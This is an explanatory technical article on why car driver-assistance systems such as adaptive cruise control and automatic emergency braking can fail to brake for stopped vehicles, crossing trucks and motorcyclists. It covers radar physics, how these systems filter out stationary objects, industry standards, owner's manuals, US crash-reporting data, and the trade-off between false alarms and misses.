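# Why driver assistance hits stopped vehicles, crossing trucks and motorcyclists

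## What driver assistance does and how it detects obstacles

Driver assistance refers to car functions that warn the driver, brake or steer while a person remains responsible for the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, states in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 could brake by themselves in an emergency. Millions of cars can also steer and control their speed at the same time. Yet for years, cars with these functions have hit the same few kinds of obstacle: stopped vehicles, tractor-trailers crossing the road, motorcycles at night, and objects such as overturned trucks.

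### Level 2 and the functions around it

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 1 system assists with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can control both together, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task", according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 driver assistance systems. At Level 3 and above, the system performs the whole driving task under at least some conditions, and US regulators call it an automated driving system.

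In everyday driving, a Level 2 system runs two functions continuously. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows to keep a set gap behind the vehicle ahead, braking gently enough for comfort. Lane centring steers to keep the car between the lane markings.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that runs in the background, with or without cruise control, and brakes hard when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Forward collision warning (FCW) uses distance and closing speed to calculate whether a collision may be near and alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, but does not brake on its own. NHTSA's rule uses "AEB" to cover the warning, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and extra brake force if the driver presses the pedal too weakly. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* describes the goal of AEB as avoiding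 the collision or reducing its severity, so a system that turns a 60 mph impact into a 35 mph one has partly succeeded.

Because ACC and AEB are separate functions, a driver who has watched a car follow traffic smoothly for an hour has learned a good deal about its ACC but almost nothing about its AEB. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, classes AEB as momentary assistance, separate from partial automation, in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. In 2026 it recommended that Ford modify BlueCruise in new vehicles to require that AEB be engaged.

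### From a measurement to the brakes

Suppose a fire truck stands in the lane 150 m ahead of a car on a highway. Before the car can brake, its sensors have to register the truck, either as reflected radio energy or as a patch of pixels in a camera image. Detection software then turns the raw signal into a candidate object. *Forward Collision Warning Using Sensor Fusion*, a worked example from the engineering-software company MathWorks, illustrates the output. The camera supplies a list of objects with their classes ten times a second and the positions of the lane boundaries twenty times a second. The radar supplies a list of objects twenty times a second, with their distances and speeds but not their classes. A motion sensor adds the car's own speed and rate of turn.

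Single detections flicker and jump, so a tracker links them over time into a "track" with one position and one velocity. Combining camera and radar measurements into one estimate is called sensor fusion. In a companion MathWorks example of AEB, one block combines the two streams of detections, a tracker produces tracks of both stationary and moving objects, and a separate decision block determines whether to brake.

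That logic depends on whether the fire truck is in the car's path. The software predicts the path from speed, rate of turn and lane boundaries, then checks whether the track lies inside it. This is difficult on a bend, where a truck parked on the shoulder can be straight ahead of the bumper and a truck in the car's own lane can be well off to one side. If the track is in the path, the software estimates how soon the car will reach it and whether the driver is already braking or steering away. It sends a command to the brakes only after these checks, and the brakes then take a moment to build up pressure.

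The system can lose the fire truck at any of these steps. Low sun may blind the camera. The detector may have no class that fits what is in the image. The tracker may discard an echo that appears in one cycle and is gone in the next, or the path prediction may place the truck in the neighbouring lane. The threat logic may wait for more certainty than the remaining distance allows, because every threshold in the chain trades misses (no response, or a late one, to a real obstacle) against false alarms (warnings or braking for nothing). Roadside witnesses and dashcam footage can show only that the car did not slow down, so engineers need the car's internal logs to tell these failures apart.

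### Radar, camera and lidar

Radar transmits radio waves, in cars usually at 77 to 79 GHz, and derives the distance, speed and direction of objects from the echoes. Motion toward or away from the sensor shifts the frequency of the echo, so radar measures closing speed directly. Darkness and bad weather affect it little. Radar is weakest at measuring direction. At 100 m, two objects that are two degrees apart as seen from the car are 3.5 m apart on the road, roughly the width of a lane, and a radar that cannot separate them cannot distinguish a car in the lane from a sign beside it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also lists clutter and multipath reflections, in which the signal bounces off a second surface and produces a "ghost" object where there is none. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes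 radar as less sensitive to static objects and prone to false detections on metal. "Less sensitive" is slightly imprecise, because a parked truck reflects as much energy as a moving one. But the parked truck has no speed of its own to set it apart from signs, bridges and guardrails, which is why early radar cruise controls ignored stationary objects.

A camera has much finer angular resolution and records colour and texture. It is the only one of these sensors that can recognise lane markings and brake lights, and it is the best at telling a van from a bus. It measures distance and speed poorly. A single image contains no depth information, so software has to estimate distance from geometry, such as how large a car appears or where its wheels meet the road. When the object is far away, a small error in the image becomes a large error in the estimated distance. Cameras also depend on light,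 and Possenti and colleagues list glare, bad weather and sudden changes in light among the conditions that degrade them.

Lidar sends out laser light and times its return, or measures a shift in its frequency, to build a three-dimensional map of points. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates lidar's angular resolution as better than a camera's, and its range as longer than a camera's but shorter than radar's. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works equally well at night, and its points show that a solid object is on the road even when software cannot classify it. Fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces weaken the return. Lidar does not record colour, and it costs more than radar.

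*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) argues for fusion, or combining data from different sensors, because no sensor completely covers the others' gaps. A typical production system pairs a camera with a radar. Hyundai's owner's manual page *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist (FCA) (Sensor Fusion)* describes a system that uses both to detect other vehicles, including motorcycles, as well as cyclists and pedestrians. Designers of such systems still have to decide what the car should do when the radar detects an object and the camera does not.

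### How much road a stop takes

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap closes. A car travelling at 62 mph (27.7 m/s) that is 100 m from a stopped truck has a time to collision of 3.6 seconds.

Braking distance follows from the same quantities. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v/a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers

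distance = v² / 2a

At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 62 mph needs 27.7² / 16, or about 48 m, to stop. It can avoid a collision only if the brakes take hold before the time to collision falls below 1.7 seconds. Until they do, the car travels about 14 m every half-second. If they take hold only 30 m from the truck, the car hits it at roughly 38 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same car at 31 mph would need only 12 m, and a system that performs well in town can still fail badly on a highway.

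ACC has to start braking much earlier because, at a gentle 3 m/s², the car needs 128 m to stop. Before braking starts, the software must detect the truck, track it and determine that it is in the car's lane, at a range where a camera's distance estimates are least accurate.

A moving vehicle ahead is far easier to avoid. If it is travelling at a steady 45 mph (20 m/s), the car behind has to slow by only 7.7 m/s to match its speed, and hard braking does that while the gap shrinks by less than 4 m. Long experience of a car following traffic smoothly is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a stationary vehicle.

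### The crashes that recur

The simplest case is a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, often a police car or fire engine at the scene of an earlier accident. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, which the sensors may first see clearly only a few seconds before a collision. A tractor-trailer on a crossing path presents its long side to the car and has almost no speed toward or away from it, which is what radar measures best. Overturned trucks, barriers and debris have shapes that rarely appear in the images used to train camera software. A motorcycle at night is a narrow target with perhaps one tail lamp, and riders have died when cars struck them from behind.

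### What US crash reports record

Much of the public data on such crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named manufacturers to report them since 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

A manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a "vulnerable road user", a term that includes motorcyclists. At 62 mph, a car travels about 830 m in 30 seconds. The order counts the system as "engaged" even if the driver only tried to switch it on and the car rejected the attempt. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to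 the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA defends the window as allowing for handovers between driver and system and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. The rule therefore covers crashes in which a driver took over a moment too late, as well as some in which the system had stopped controlling the car well before the impact.

The order changed on 16 June 2025. A crash that leads only to a tow-away no longer has to be reported for Level 2 systems, but still does for automated driving systems. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports of the same crash, so totals from before and after that date are not fully comparable. The agency expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from some 43 manufacturers, and plans a rulemaking to make the order a permanent regulation.

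How complete the crash data are depends on the car's data connection. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically learns of nearly every air-bag deployment, while others may not learn of a crash until a customer complains. The NTSB found that Ford had no way to learn of two crashes the board investigated, and concluded that nobody can guarantee that the Level 2 data are complete. Manufacturers also do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes. Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site and harsh critic of Tesla, says the company probably also has the most miles driven with driver assistance. A crash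 rate cannot be calculated without those miles, which NHTSA declined to collect in its 2026 notice. The agency calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects.

Manufacturers may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the narrative of the crash, the version of the automation, and whether the car was in the conditions the system was designed for. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla can evidently release narratives, since Electrek reported in May 2026 that it had done so for all 17 crashes involving its robotaxis, which count as automated driving systems. Because the version field is hidden for Tesla's Level 2 cars, the public file doesn't show whether Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, as Electrek notes of a fatal crash in Clute, Texas.

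Electrek's journalists work around the redactions by matching the remaining fields (city, month, vehicle, speed, time) to local news. This adds information to the record. For example, when a Tesla crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026 and killed an oncoming driver, police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the company's federal report marked driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

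But a crash with the system engaged does not by itself prove a perception failure. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched a report to an October 2025 crash in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup ran into the back of a Model 3. The report lists the Tesla as stopped in a freeway lane with the system engaged. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) pairs it with a Florida crash from the same month, in which a truck hit another stationary Model 3. Each car may have stopped because the system braked for a false alarm, the car broke down, the driver stopped it, or the system halted it after the driver ceased to respond. In another fatal crash, in Katy, Texas, Tesla said the driver had overridden the system.

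Investigators could settle some of these cases if cars recorded more data. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to record, at a minimum, whether each assistance system was available, whether it was engaged or had failed to engage, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The list does not include the objects the software detected, so the most detailed accounts of why a car failed to brake still come from full investigations of single crashes.

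## 1990s to 2000s: Radar cruise control that ignores stationary objects

The first radar-based ACC systems went on sale in the 1990s. They followed moving traffic and ignored anything that stood still. The radar receives the echo of a stopped car, but software discards it, so the common explanation that radar "cannot see" a stopped car is wrong. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, reviewed research, road tests, manuals and standards on automotive radar and concluded that these sensors detect stationary objects well. Software often ignores the detections, especially if it has never tracked the object in motion, because the car might otherwise brake for a bridge.

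The cruise control in Mercedes-Benz's 2001 Distronic system did not react to stationary objects, but a separate distance warning using the same radar could light a lamp and sound a tone for a stationary obstacle in the car's path. A plausible reason is that needless braking on a highway can cause a crash, while a false warning only annoys the driver.

### How radar measures distance and speed

An echo from a truck 100 m ahead returns after 0.67 millionths of a second. Most car radars measure that delay indirectly, by transmitting continuously while sweeping the frequency up and down at a steady rate. This method is called frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar.

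Suppose the frequency rises by 150 MHz in one millisecond. While the signal travels to the truck and back, the transmitter climbs another 100 kHz. The receiver mixes the echo with the signal going out at that moment, which produces a tone at the difference between the two frequencies. Engineers call this the beat frequency, *f_b*, and it gives the distance *R*:

R = c · f_b / 2S

Here *c* is the speed of light and *S* is the sweep rate. An object twice as far away produces a tone with twice the frequency.

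If the gap is closing, each wave crest has slightly less far to travel than the one before it, so the echo returns at a higher frequency. This Doppler shift is

f = 2v / λ

where *v* is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. The factor of two appears because the motion shortens both the outward and the return trip. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a closing speed of 30 m/s (67 mph) shifts the echo by about 15.4 kHz.

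Distance and speed therefore both change the same tone, and the radar separates them by comparing the upward and downward sweeps. For the truck in this example, the tone drops to 84.6 kHz during the upward sweep and rises to 115.4 kHz during the downward sweep. The average, 100 kHz, gives the distance, and half the difference, 15.4 kHz, gives the speed.

With ten objects ahead, the radar receives ten tones on each sweep, and if it pairs tones from different objects, it detects an object that does not exist. Newer radars largely avoid this problem by sending a rapid series of short sweeps and measuring how the phase of the echo changes from one sweep to the next. A series lasting 20 milliseconds can separate two objects whose speeds differ by only 0.1 m/s.

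### Sorting echoes by speed over the ground

Early radars measured speed far better than direction, so speed was the natural quantity to sort by. Wheel sensors supply the car's own speed. Subtracting the closing speed from it gives the object's speed over the ground along the line of sight. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, the results look like this:

| Object ahead | Closing speed | Doppler shift | Speed over the ground |
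|---|---|---|---|
| Car travelling the same way at 25 m/s | 5 m/s | 2.6 kHz | 25 m/s |
| Oncoming car at 25 m/s | 55 m/s | 28.2 kHz | −25 m/s |
| Stopped car | 30 m/s | 15.4 kHz | 0 |
| Bridge, sign, guardrail post or manhole cover | 30 m/s | 15.4 kHz | 0 |

The software makes a small correction for objects to one side, because the car is not heading straight at them. A signpost 10 degrees off the car's heading closes at 29.5 m/s instead of 30. The software also allows a margin, since a 2 percent error in the car's measured speed is 0.6 m/s. It treats anything within that margin as stationary, including a truck crossing at a right angle.

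Speed does not distinguish the last two rows of the table. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers*, published in 2018 after several Teslas had struck stationary objects, traces the stationary-object filter to this problem. Designers built ACC for freeways, where nearly every stationary object is beside or above the road. Early systems could not identify the few in the lane, so engineers programmed them to ignore all stationary objects and relied on the driver to respond to a blocked lane.

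Some invented but reasonable numbers show why designers were under pressure to ignore stationary objects. Suppose a car passes 20 strong stationary reflectors per kilometre, and its software correctly places 999 out of every 1,000 outside the lane. At 100 km/h, the car would still brake for nothing twice an hour. Few buyers would keep using such a system, and the false braking would endanger the drivers behind them.

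The early systems also braked weakly. Distronic in 2001 used at most 20 percent of the car's braking power and detected vehicles up to about 150 m away. If full braking is 8 m/s², a fifth of it is 1.6 m/s², and a car traveling at 30 m/s (67 mph) would need 281 m to stop. Even if the system recognized a stopped car at maximum range, it would have hit it at about 46 mph unless the driver braked. Filtering out stationary objects therefore reduced safety less in 2001 than it would in later cars with stronger automatic braking.

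For NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005), General Motors lent 11 Buick LeSabres equipped with ACC and FCW to 96 ordinary drivers, who covered 137,000 miles. One forward radar served both systems, and the engineers had separate terms for the closest vehicle and the closest stationary object in the car's path. Drivers widely accepted the ACC but had mixed opinions of the warnings. The project team expected those opinions to improve with fewer false alarms. ACC and FCW also differ in other ways, so comparing their acceptance does not isolate the effect of stationary objects, but the test does show that false alarms were a practical obstacle to acceptance, even when the system only alerted the driver.

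### Bridges and the missing height measurement

A radar could distinguish a stopped car from a bridge by measuring exactly where each echo came from, but the angles are very small. A bridge 5 m above the sensor is only 2.9 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 100 m, and 1.9 degrees at 150 m.

The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 77 GHz, a beam 3 degrees wide needs an antenna about 7 cm across, and a 1-degree beam needs about 22 cm. At 100 m, the 3-degree beam is 5.2 m wide, which is wider than a lane.

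Early sensors narrowed down an object's left-right angle by comparing the strength of its echo in neighbouring beams, or by scanning one beam from side to side. They had no equivalent way to measure its vertical angle, so they reported each object's distance, speed and left-right angle, but not its height.

Even a narrow vertical beam can detect bridges overhead. If it is 3 degrees tall and perfectly level, it extends 1.5 degrees above the horizontal, so on a flat road a bridge 100 m away lies outside its nominal edge. But a radar beam fades gradually, and a large steel structure reflects strongly enough to register from the fringe. Roads are also not always flat. If the nose of the car rises by 1 degree, the centre of the beam moves up by 1.75 m at 100 m, and a dip in the road can put the bridge directly ahead of the sensor. A narrower beam would lose vehicles on hills, and Scholtes and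 Eckstein list changes in gradient among the known reasons for lost targets.

False braking for overhead structures persisted in later cars. The driver-assistance company comma.ai searched its driving recordings for emergency braking when the driver had not intervened. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, overhead structures triggered two of the ten events, and a plastic container and a metal plate lying on the road triggered two more. Ten events are too few to give a rate, but they confirm that harmless stationary objects could trigger emergency braking. Scholtes and Eckstein also cite a survey in which Tesla owners reported both false alarms at overhead structures and failures to brake for stationary vehicles.

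Engineers did find an indirect way to estimate height. Part of the signal travels straight to the object, and part bounces off the road on the way. As the car approaches, the two parts alternately reinforce and cancel each other, so the echo grows and fades, faster for higher objects. For a sensor half a metre above the road, the echo from a bridge 5 m above the sensor goes through almost five cycles as the car drives from 150 m away to 100 m away, while the echo from a reflector at the sensor's own height goes through less than half a cycle. Real cars reflect from several heights at once, which makes the pattern less regular.

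This evidence also takes time to collect. At 30 m/s the car needs 1.7 seconds to cover those 50 m, which leaves it 100 m from the obstacle. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would still stop it in 56 m. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² would take 150 m, so the evidence would come too late for ACC to stop the car comfortably.

### Ghost echoes and the detection threshold

Multipath reflections add to the clutter because the receiver cannot directly measure which route an echo took. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) describes three routes that commonly create ghost objects in real traffic.

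Guardrails and concrete walls reflect radar like mirrors. Suppose a car is 50 m ahead in the same lane and a guardrail runs parallel to the road, 3 m to the left. The signal can travel to the rail, on to the car and back the same way. The radar then reports a second vehicle 6 m to the left of the real one and at almost the same distance, which may put it on the opposite carriageway. This false vehicle moves like a real one because it copies the car's motion.

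A signal can also bounce off the car ahead, then off the radar's own car, and make the round trip again, which doubles the measured distance and closing speed. A vehicle 50 m ahead that is closing at 5 m/s then also appears as a ghost 100 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s. With trucks, waves bounce between the underbody and the road before returning, and the delay makes the radar report an object beyond the truck.

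Kopp and colleagues built an algorithm that checks each moving detection against these routes. In recordings from roads outside towns, it typically found a large part of the ghosts while rejecting few real detections. They left out stationary detections, which include stopped cars, because a stationary ghost cannot be told apart from a reflection off the ground. A stationary object can also appear to be moving if its echo bounces twice, because the software then corrects for the car's own motion along the wrong direction.

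Guardrails can also cause tracking errors. Scholtes and Eckstein note that guardrail posts reflect radar very strongly, and that software can mistake them for an object travelling alongside the car at the same speed. This happens because, as the car passes one post, the next takes its place at the same distance.

This sorting begins after the radar has separated echoes from background noise. The signal processor arranges the received energy in a grid, where each cell represents one distance and one speed. Because the background is much stronger beside a steel barrier than on an open road, the processor calculates a separate threshold for each cell by averaging the energy in the surrounding cells and multiplying it by a set factor. It counts the cell as a detection only if the cell's energy exceeds that threshold. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector because it aims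 to let through the same share of noise everywhere.

Suppose the factor is 5 and a stopped car returns 40 units of energy. On an open road, the surrounding cells might average 2 units, so the threshold is 10 and the radar detects the car. Beside a guardrail, they might average 12, which raises the threshold to 60, and the radar misses the same car. The guardrail is much less likely to mask a moving car, because the car's speed puts it in a part of the grid that the guardrail leaves empty. In a cluttered scene, a stopped car may therefore never become a detection for later software to reject, even though the antenna always receives some energy from it.

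### Why ACC stops behind one car and ignores another

A system that ignored every stationary object would be useless in a traffic jam, because it would drop the car ahead the moment that car stopped. Engineers solved this by having the software record whether each tracked object has moved relative to the ground. If it has, the software treats it as a vehicle and keeps it as a target after it stops. Signs and bridges never move, so past movement is very strong evidence that an object is a vehicle.

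ACC can bring a car to a standstill in a queue. Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* describes a system that can slow down and stop if the vehicle it has detected ahead does so. Honda warns that the system's limited braking may not be enough if that vehicle stops quickly.

The rule fails when the obstacle stopped before the radar could track it. At 30 m/s, a radar with a range of 150 m covers the next five seconds of driving. If a car breaks down and stops ten seconds before the next one arrives, the radar never detects it moving. A driver can therefore see the ACC brake for one stopped car and ignore a similar one on the same journey.

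A vehicle ahead can also hide the obstacle until it changes lanes, which is called the cut-out case. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page from a 2022 manual for Ram trucks, explains that if the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one, the system treats the stopped vehicle as a stationary object because "it did not previously detect movement from it".

### The ISO standard and owners' manuals

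The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has allowed adaptive cruise control (ACC) to ignore stationary targets since its first ACC standard, *Transport information and control systems* (2002). A manufacturer whose system ignored them had to inform the driver "at least by a statement in the vehicle owner's manual". The standard described ACC as a function for highways in free-flowing traffic, which excluded stop-and-go driving and emergency braking.

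The third edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), covers systems that work down to a standstill. These must try to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, within their limited braking ability. The exemption for stationary targets remained, and it also covers slow-moving ones. An object is slow-moving if its speed is below 1 m/s or 10 percent of the approaching car's speed, whichever is greater. For a car at 30 m/s the limit is 3 m/s, or 6.7 mph, so the exemption can cover the tail of a crawling traffic jam. A draft fourth edition keeps the exemption.

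Audi's *adaptive cruise control* states without qualification that the system does not respond to stationary obstacles. Toyota's *Dynamic radar cruise control* says only that the sensor may not correctly detect some vehicles, including a vehicle stopped in the lane or a motorcycle travelling in it. Toyota adds that the approach warning may then also fail to sound.

In a 2020 manual, Mercedes-Benz still said that Distronic might not react to stationary vehicles. By then the system could use up to half of the car's braking power. Assuming again that full braking is 8 m/s², half of it can stop a car from 30 m/s in about 113 m. That is well within the 150 m range of the 2001 radar, so weak brakes no longer explained the limitation.

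Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* describes what happens when the car ahead moves away and reveals a stationary vehicle. Below about 30 km/h (20 mph), the system slows down for the stationary vehicle. Above that speed, it will "ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed". Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* contains almost the same warning. The car accelerates because ACC returns to the speed the driver set when it has no accepted target ahead. A car that was following at 45 mph with 65 mph selected therefore speeds up toward the obstacle.

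Geometry helps explain why low speed makes such a difference. At 30 km/h, gentle braking stops the car in about 12 m, so the software can wait until an object is close before responding. At 15 m, a 3-degree beam is only 0.8 m wide, and a bridge 5 m above the sensor is 18 degrees up, far outside the beam. This removes most of the ambiguity, but some remains even at walking pace. Below 5 km/h, Polestar's system hands control back to the driver if it cannot distinguish a stationary vehicle from something like a speed bump.

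Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, for the Model Y, warns that cruise control may not brake for a stationary vehicle revealed when the car ahead moves out of the way, especially above 50 mph. Scholtes and Eckstein found that Tesla had earlier described its system as unable to detect stationary vehicles, then narrowed the warning to higher speeds and cases where the car ahead moves out of the way. Tesla kept the narrower warning after it stopped using forward radar, so radar cannot be the only cause of the problem.

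These documents show that the behaviour was known, permitted and disclosed. They are poor evidence of how often it occurs, because a manufacturer has legal reasons to write "may not" whether the system nearly always works or rarely does. The warnings are also useful only if drivers read them.

Adding lane-keeping to ACC did not by itself remove the filter. According to Ars Technica, carmakers often bought that system, with its own camera, from a different supplier, and the two systems did not necessarily share data. The cruise control could therefore act on radar alone even when the camera had a clear view of a parked truck. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst and former automotive engineer, told the publication in 2018 that it was "pretty much universal" for vehicles to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds.

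### What imaging radar changes

Imaging radars, the high-resolution sensors available in 2025 and 2026, add the missing height measurement. They use many antennas arranged horizontally and vertically. Each transmitter-receiver pair acts as a separate antenna position, so 12 transmitters and 16 receivers provide 192 positions. Spreading these positions over a wider area produces a finer beam without a large dish.

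A radar with a resolution of 1 degree horizontally and vertically can separate objects 1.75 m apart at a distance of 100 m. At that distance, it can clearly distinguish the bridge 5 m above the sensor from a car beneath it. At 150 m, where comfortable braking from 30 m/s has to begin, the two are still 1.9 degrees apart. At 300 m, the separation falls to just under 1 degree and they merge again. When the radar can separate them, software can accept a stopped car as a target without having tracked it in motion, because the measurements are evidence that the object is standing in the lane. The finer horizontal resolution also helps to separate the car from a sign on the shoulder.

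Low objects remain difficult because the radar can't easily resolve their height. A box 30 cm tall spans only 0.17 degrees at 100 m, and resolving that would take an antenna about 1.3 m high. At that distance, height alone will not distinguish the box from a steel plate that the car could safely drive over. The radar also measures angles from its own position, so the software has to account for the car's pitch and any rise or fall in the road. An error of 1 degree shifts the estimated height of an object 150 m away by 2.6 m, about half the bridge's height above the sensor.

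Resolution figures like these set an upper limit on performance, but how often a car brakes for bridges or misses stopped trucks also depends on the detection threshold, the tracker and the predicted path. In 2021, Scholtes and Eckstein expected developments such as imaging radar to add to the factors engineers have to examine.

Multipath also affects radars that measure direction more finely, because walls and guardrails still reflect the signal. Kopp and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a neural network to find false detections in the output of a high-resolution three-dimensional radar. A stationary false detection in the lane at the height of a car would pass the height test that filters out bridges.

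## 2003 to 2015: Emergency braking and the balance between false alarms and misses

In 2003 Honda began selling a car in Japan that could brake by itself when its radar indicated an imminent collision. At high speed, the system usually braked too late to prevent the crash but early enough to make it less severe. Honda named it the Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS), a name it still uses. Volvo's City Safety followed in 2008. It used a short-range laser sensor and worked only at speeds up to about 19 mph, at which a car can stop within a few metres, so it could often prevent the crash.

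AEB could not ignore stationary objects as ACC did, because it is meant to act when the driver fails to react, and in many rear-end crashes the vehicle ahead has already stopped. Yet AEB often relied on the same radar as ACC. Engineers had to let some echoes from stationary objects trigger the brakes, even though any of those echoes could come from a bridge.

### A score and a threshold

Detection software typically scores each object ahead by how closely its measurements resemble those of a real obstacle. The car brakes if the score passes a threshold. Some harmless objects score higher than some real obstacles, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, and raising it causes more misses.

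Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) published enough data in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* to quantify this trade-off between false alarms and misses. They fitted a golf cart with a radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal. When the radar finds an object, the software examines only the small patch of the camera image where that object should be. It scores the patch by the share of pixels that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. A person or a motorcycle has many more edges than empty road or sky. The method needs no neural network and takes about an eighth of a millisecond per patch.

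The first author labelled 317 patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The counts below come from the paper or are calculated from its rates.

| Threshold (share of edge pixels) | Obstacles missed, of 159 | Non-obstacles accepted, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 1 | 80 |
| 5% | 28 | 27 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 10% | 34 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the same information. The vertical axis is the share of real obstacles the system detects, and the horizontal axis is the share of harmless objects it mistakes for obstacles. Each threshold gives one point. The cart's setting detects 99 percent of obstacles and mistakes 51 percent of harmless objects for them, while the 8 percent threshold gives 82 and 15 percent. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, and a score unrelated to obstacles would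 give a diagonal line.

The area under the curve measures how well the score separates obstacles from non-obstacles. Here it is 0.898, so a randomly chosen obstacle scores higher than a randomly chosen non-obstacle about 90 percent of the time. The area does not help with choosing a threshold, but the table rules out 10 percent, which misses five more obstacles than 8 percent and allows just as many false acceptances.

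Akula and colleagues deliberately picked patches from across the range of edge scores, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. The rates also cover the camera check alone, whereas the cart brakes only if the radar has a confirmed track as well.

### Why most activations can be false

An ROC curve does not show how often a car meets real obstacles and harmless objects. Suppose, for illustration, that a car assesses 150,000 harmless roadside or overhead objects a year and brakes for one in a million of them. That gives 0.15 false brakes a year, or one every six or seven years. Suppose also that the driver needs emergency braking once in ten years and the system never misses. The car then makes an average of 0.25 emergency brakes a year, and 60 percent of them are false.

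In general,

false share = N·f / (N·f + r·h)

where *N* is the number of harmless objects per year, *f* the false-alarm rate per object, *r* the number of real emergencies per year and *h* the share of them that the system detects. The result is so high because *N* is more than a million times larger than *r*.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in ten million would reduce the share of activations that are false to 13 percent. The share also depends on how often the driver needs help. At the original rate, 88 percent of activations would be false for someone who needs help only once in 50 years, so careful drivers are likely to see a higher share of false activations from AEB. Each owner would barely notice false alarms at that rate, but a million such cars would brake falsely 150,000 times a year.

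Such a system can still be worth having, because a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. In *Designing the Waveform Bandwidth and Time Duration of Automotive Radars*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2020) assign one penalty to a warning in a safe situation and another to a late or absent warning in a dangerous one, then look for the design with the lowest total penalty.

The same reasoning applies to the invented car. Suppose a stricter threshold would halve its false brakes, from 0.15 to 0.075 a year, but miss 5 percent of real emergencies, or 0.005 a year. It would prevent 15 false brakes for each emergency it missed, so it is the better choice only if a missed emergency does less than 15 times the harm of a false brake. The harm is probably well over 15 times as great, because a missed emergency usually ends in a crash and most false brakes just startle the driver. A manufacturer may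 still prefer the stricter threshold, since owners complain about false braking but often blame themselves for a crash that the car did nothing to prevent.

More accurate radar measurements reduce both false alarms and misses. In the model that Ruan and colleagues use, the total penalty for these mistakes depends on a weighted sum of the radar's errors in distance and closing speed. A wider frequency band improves the distance estimate, and a longer signal improves the speed estimate. Both use up radio spectrum that other cars' radars need, so the paper calculates the best division between the two.

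### Requiring radar and camera to agree

With two sensors, designers can demand that both detect an obstacle before the car brakes. Suppose, again for illustration, that radar and camera each wrongly accept one harmless object in a thousand, that the radar misses 2 percent of real obstacles and the camera 5 percent, and that their errors are independent. For a car that assesses 150,000 harmless objects a year, the results are:

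| Rule for braking | False brakes per year | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 150 | 2% |
| Camera alone | 150 | 5% |
| Both must agree | 0.15 | 6.9% |
| Either is enough | about 300 | 0.1% |

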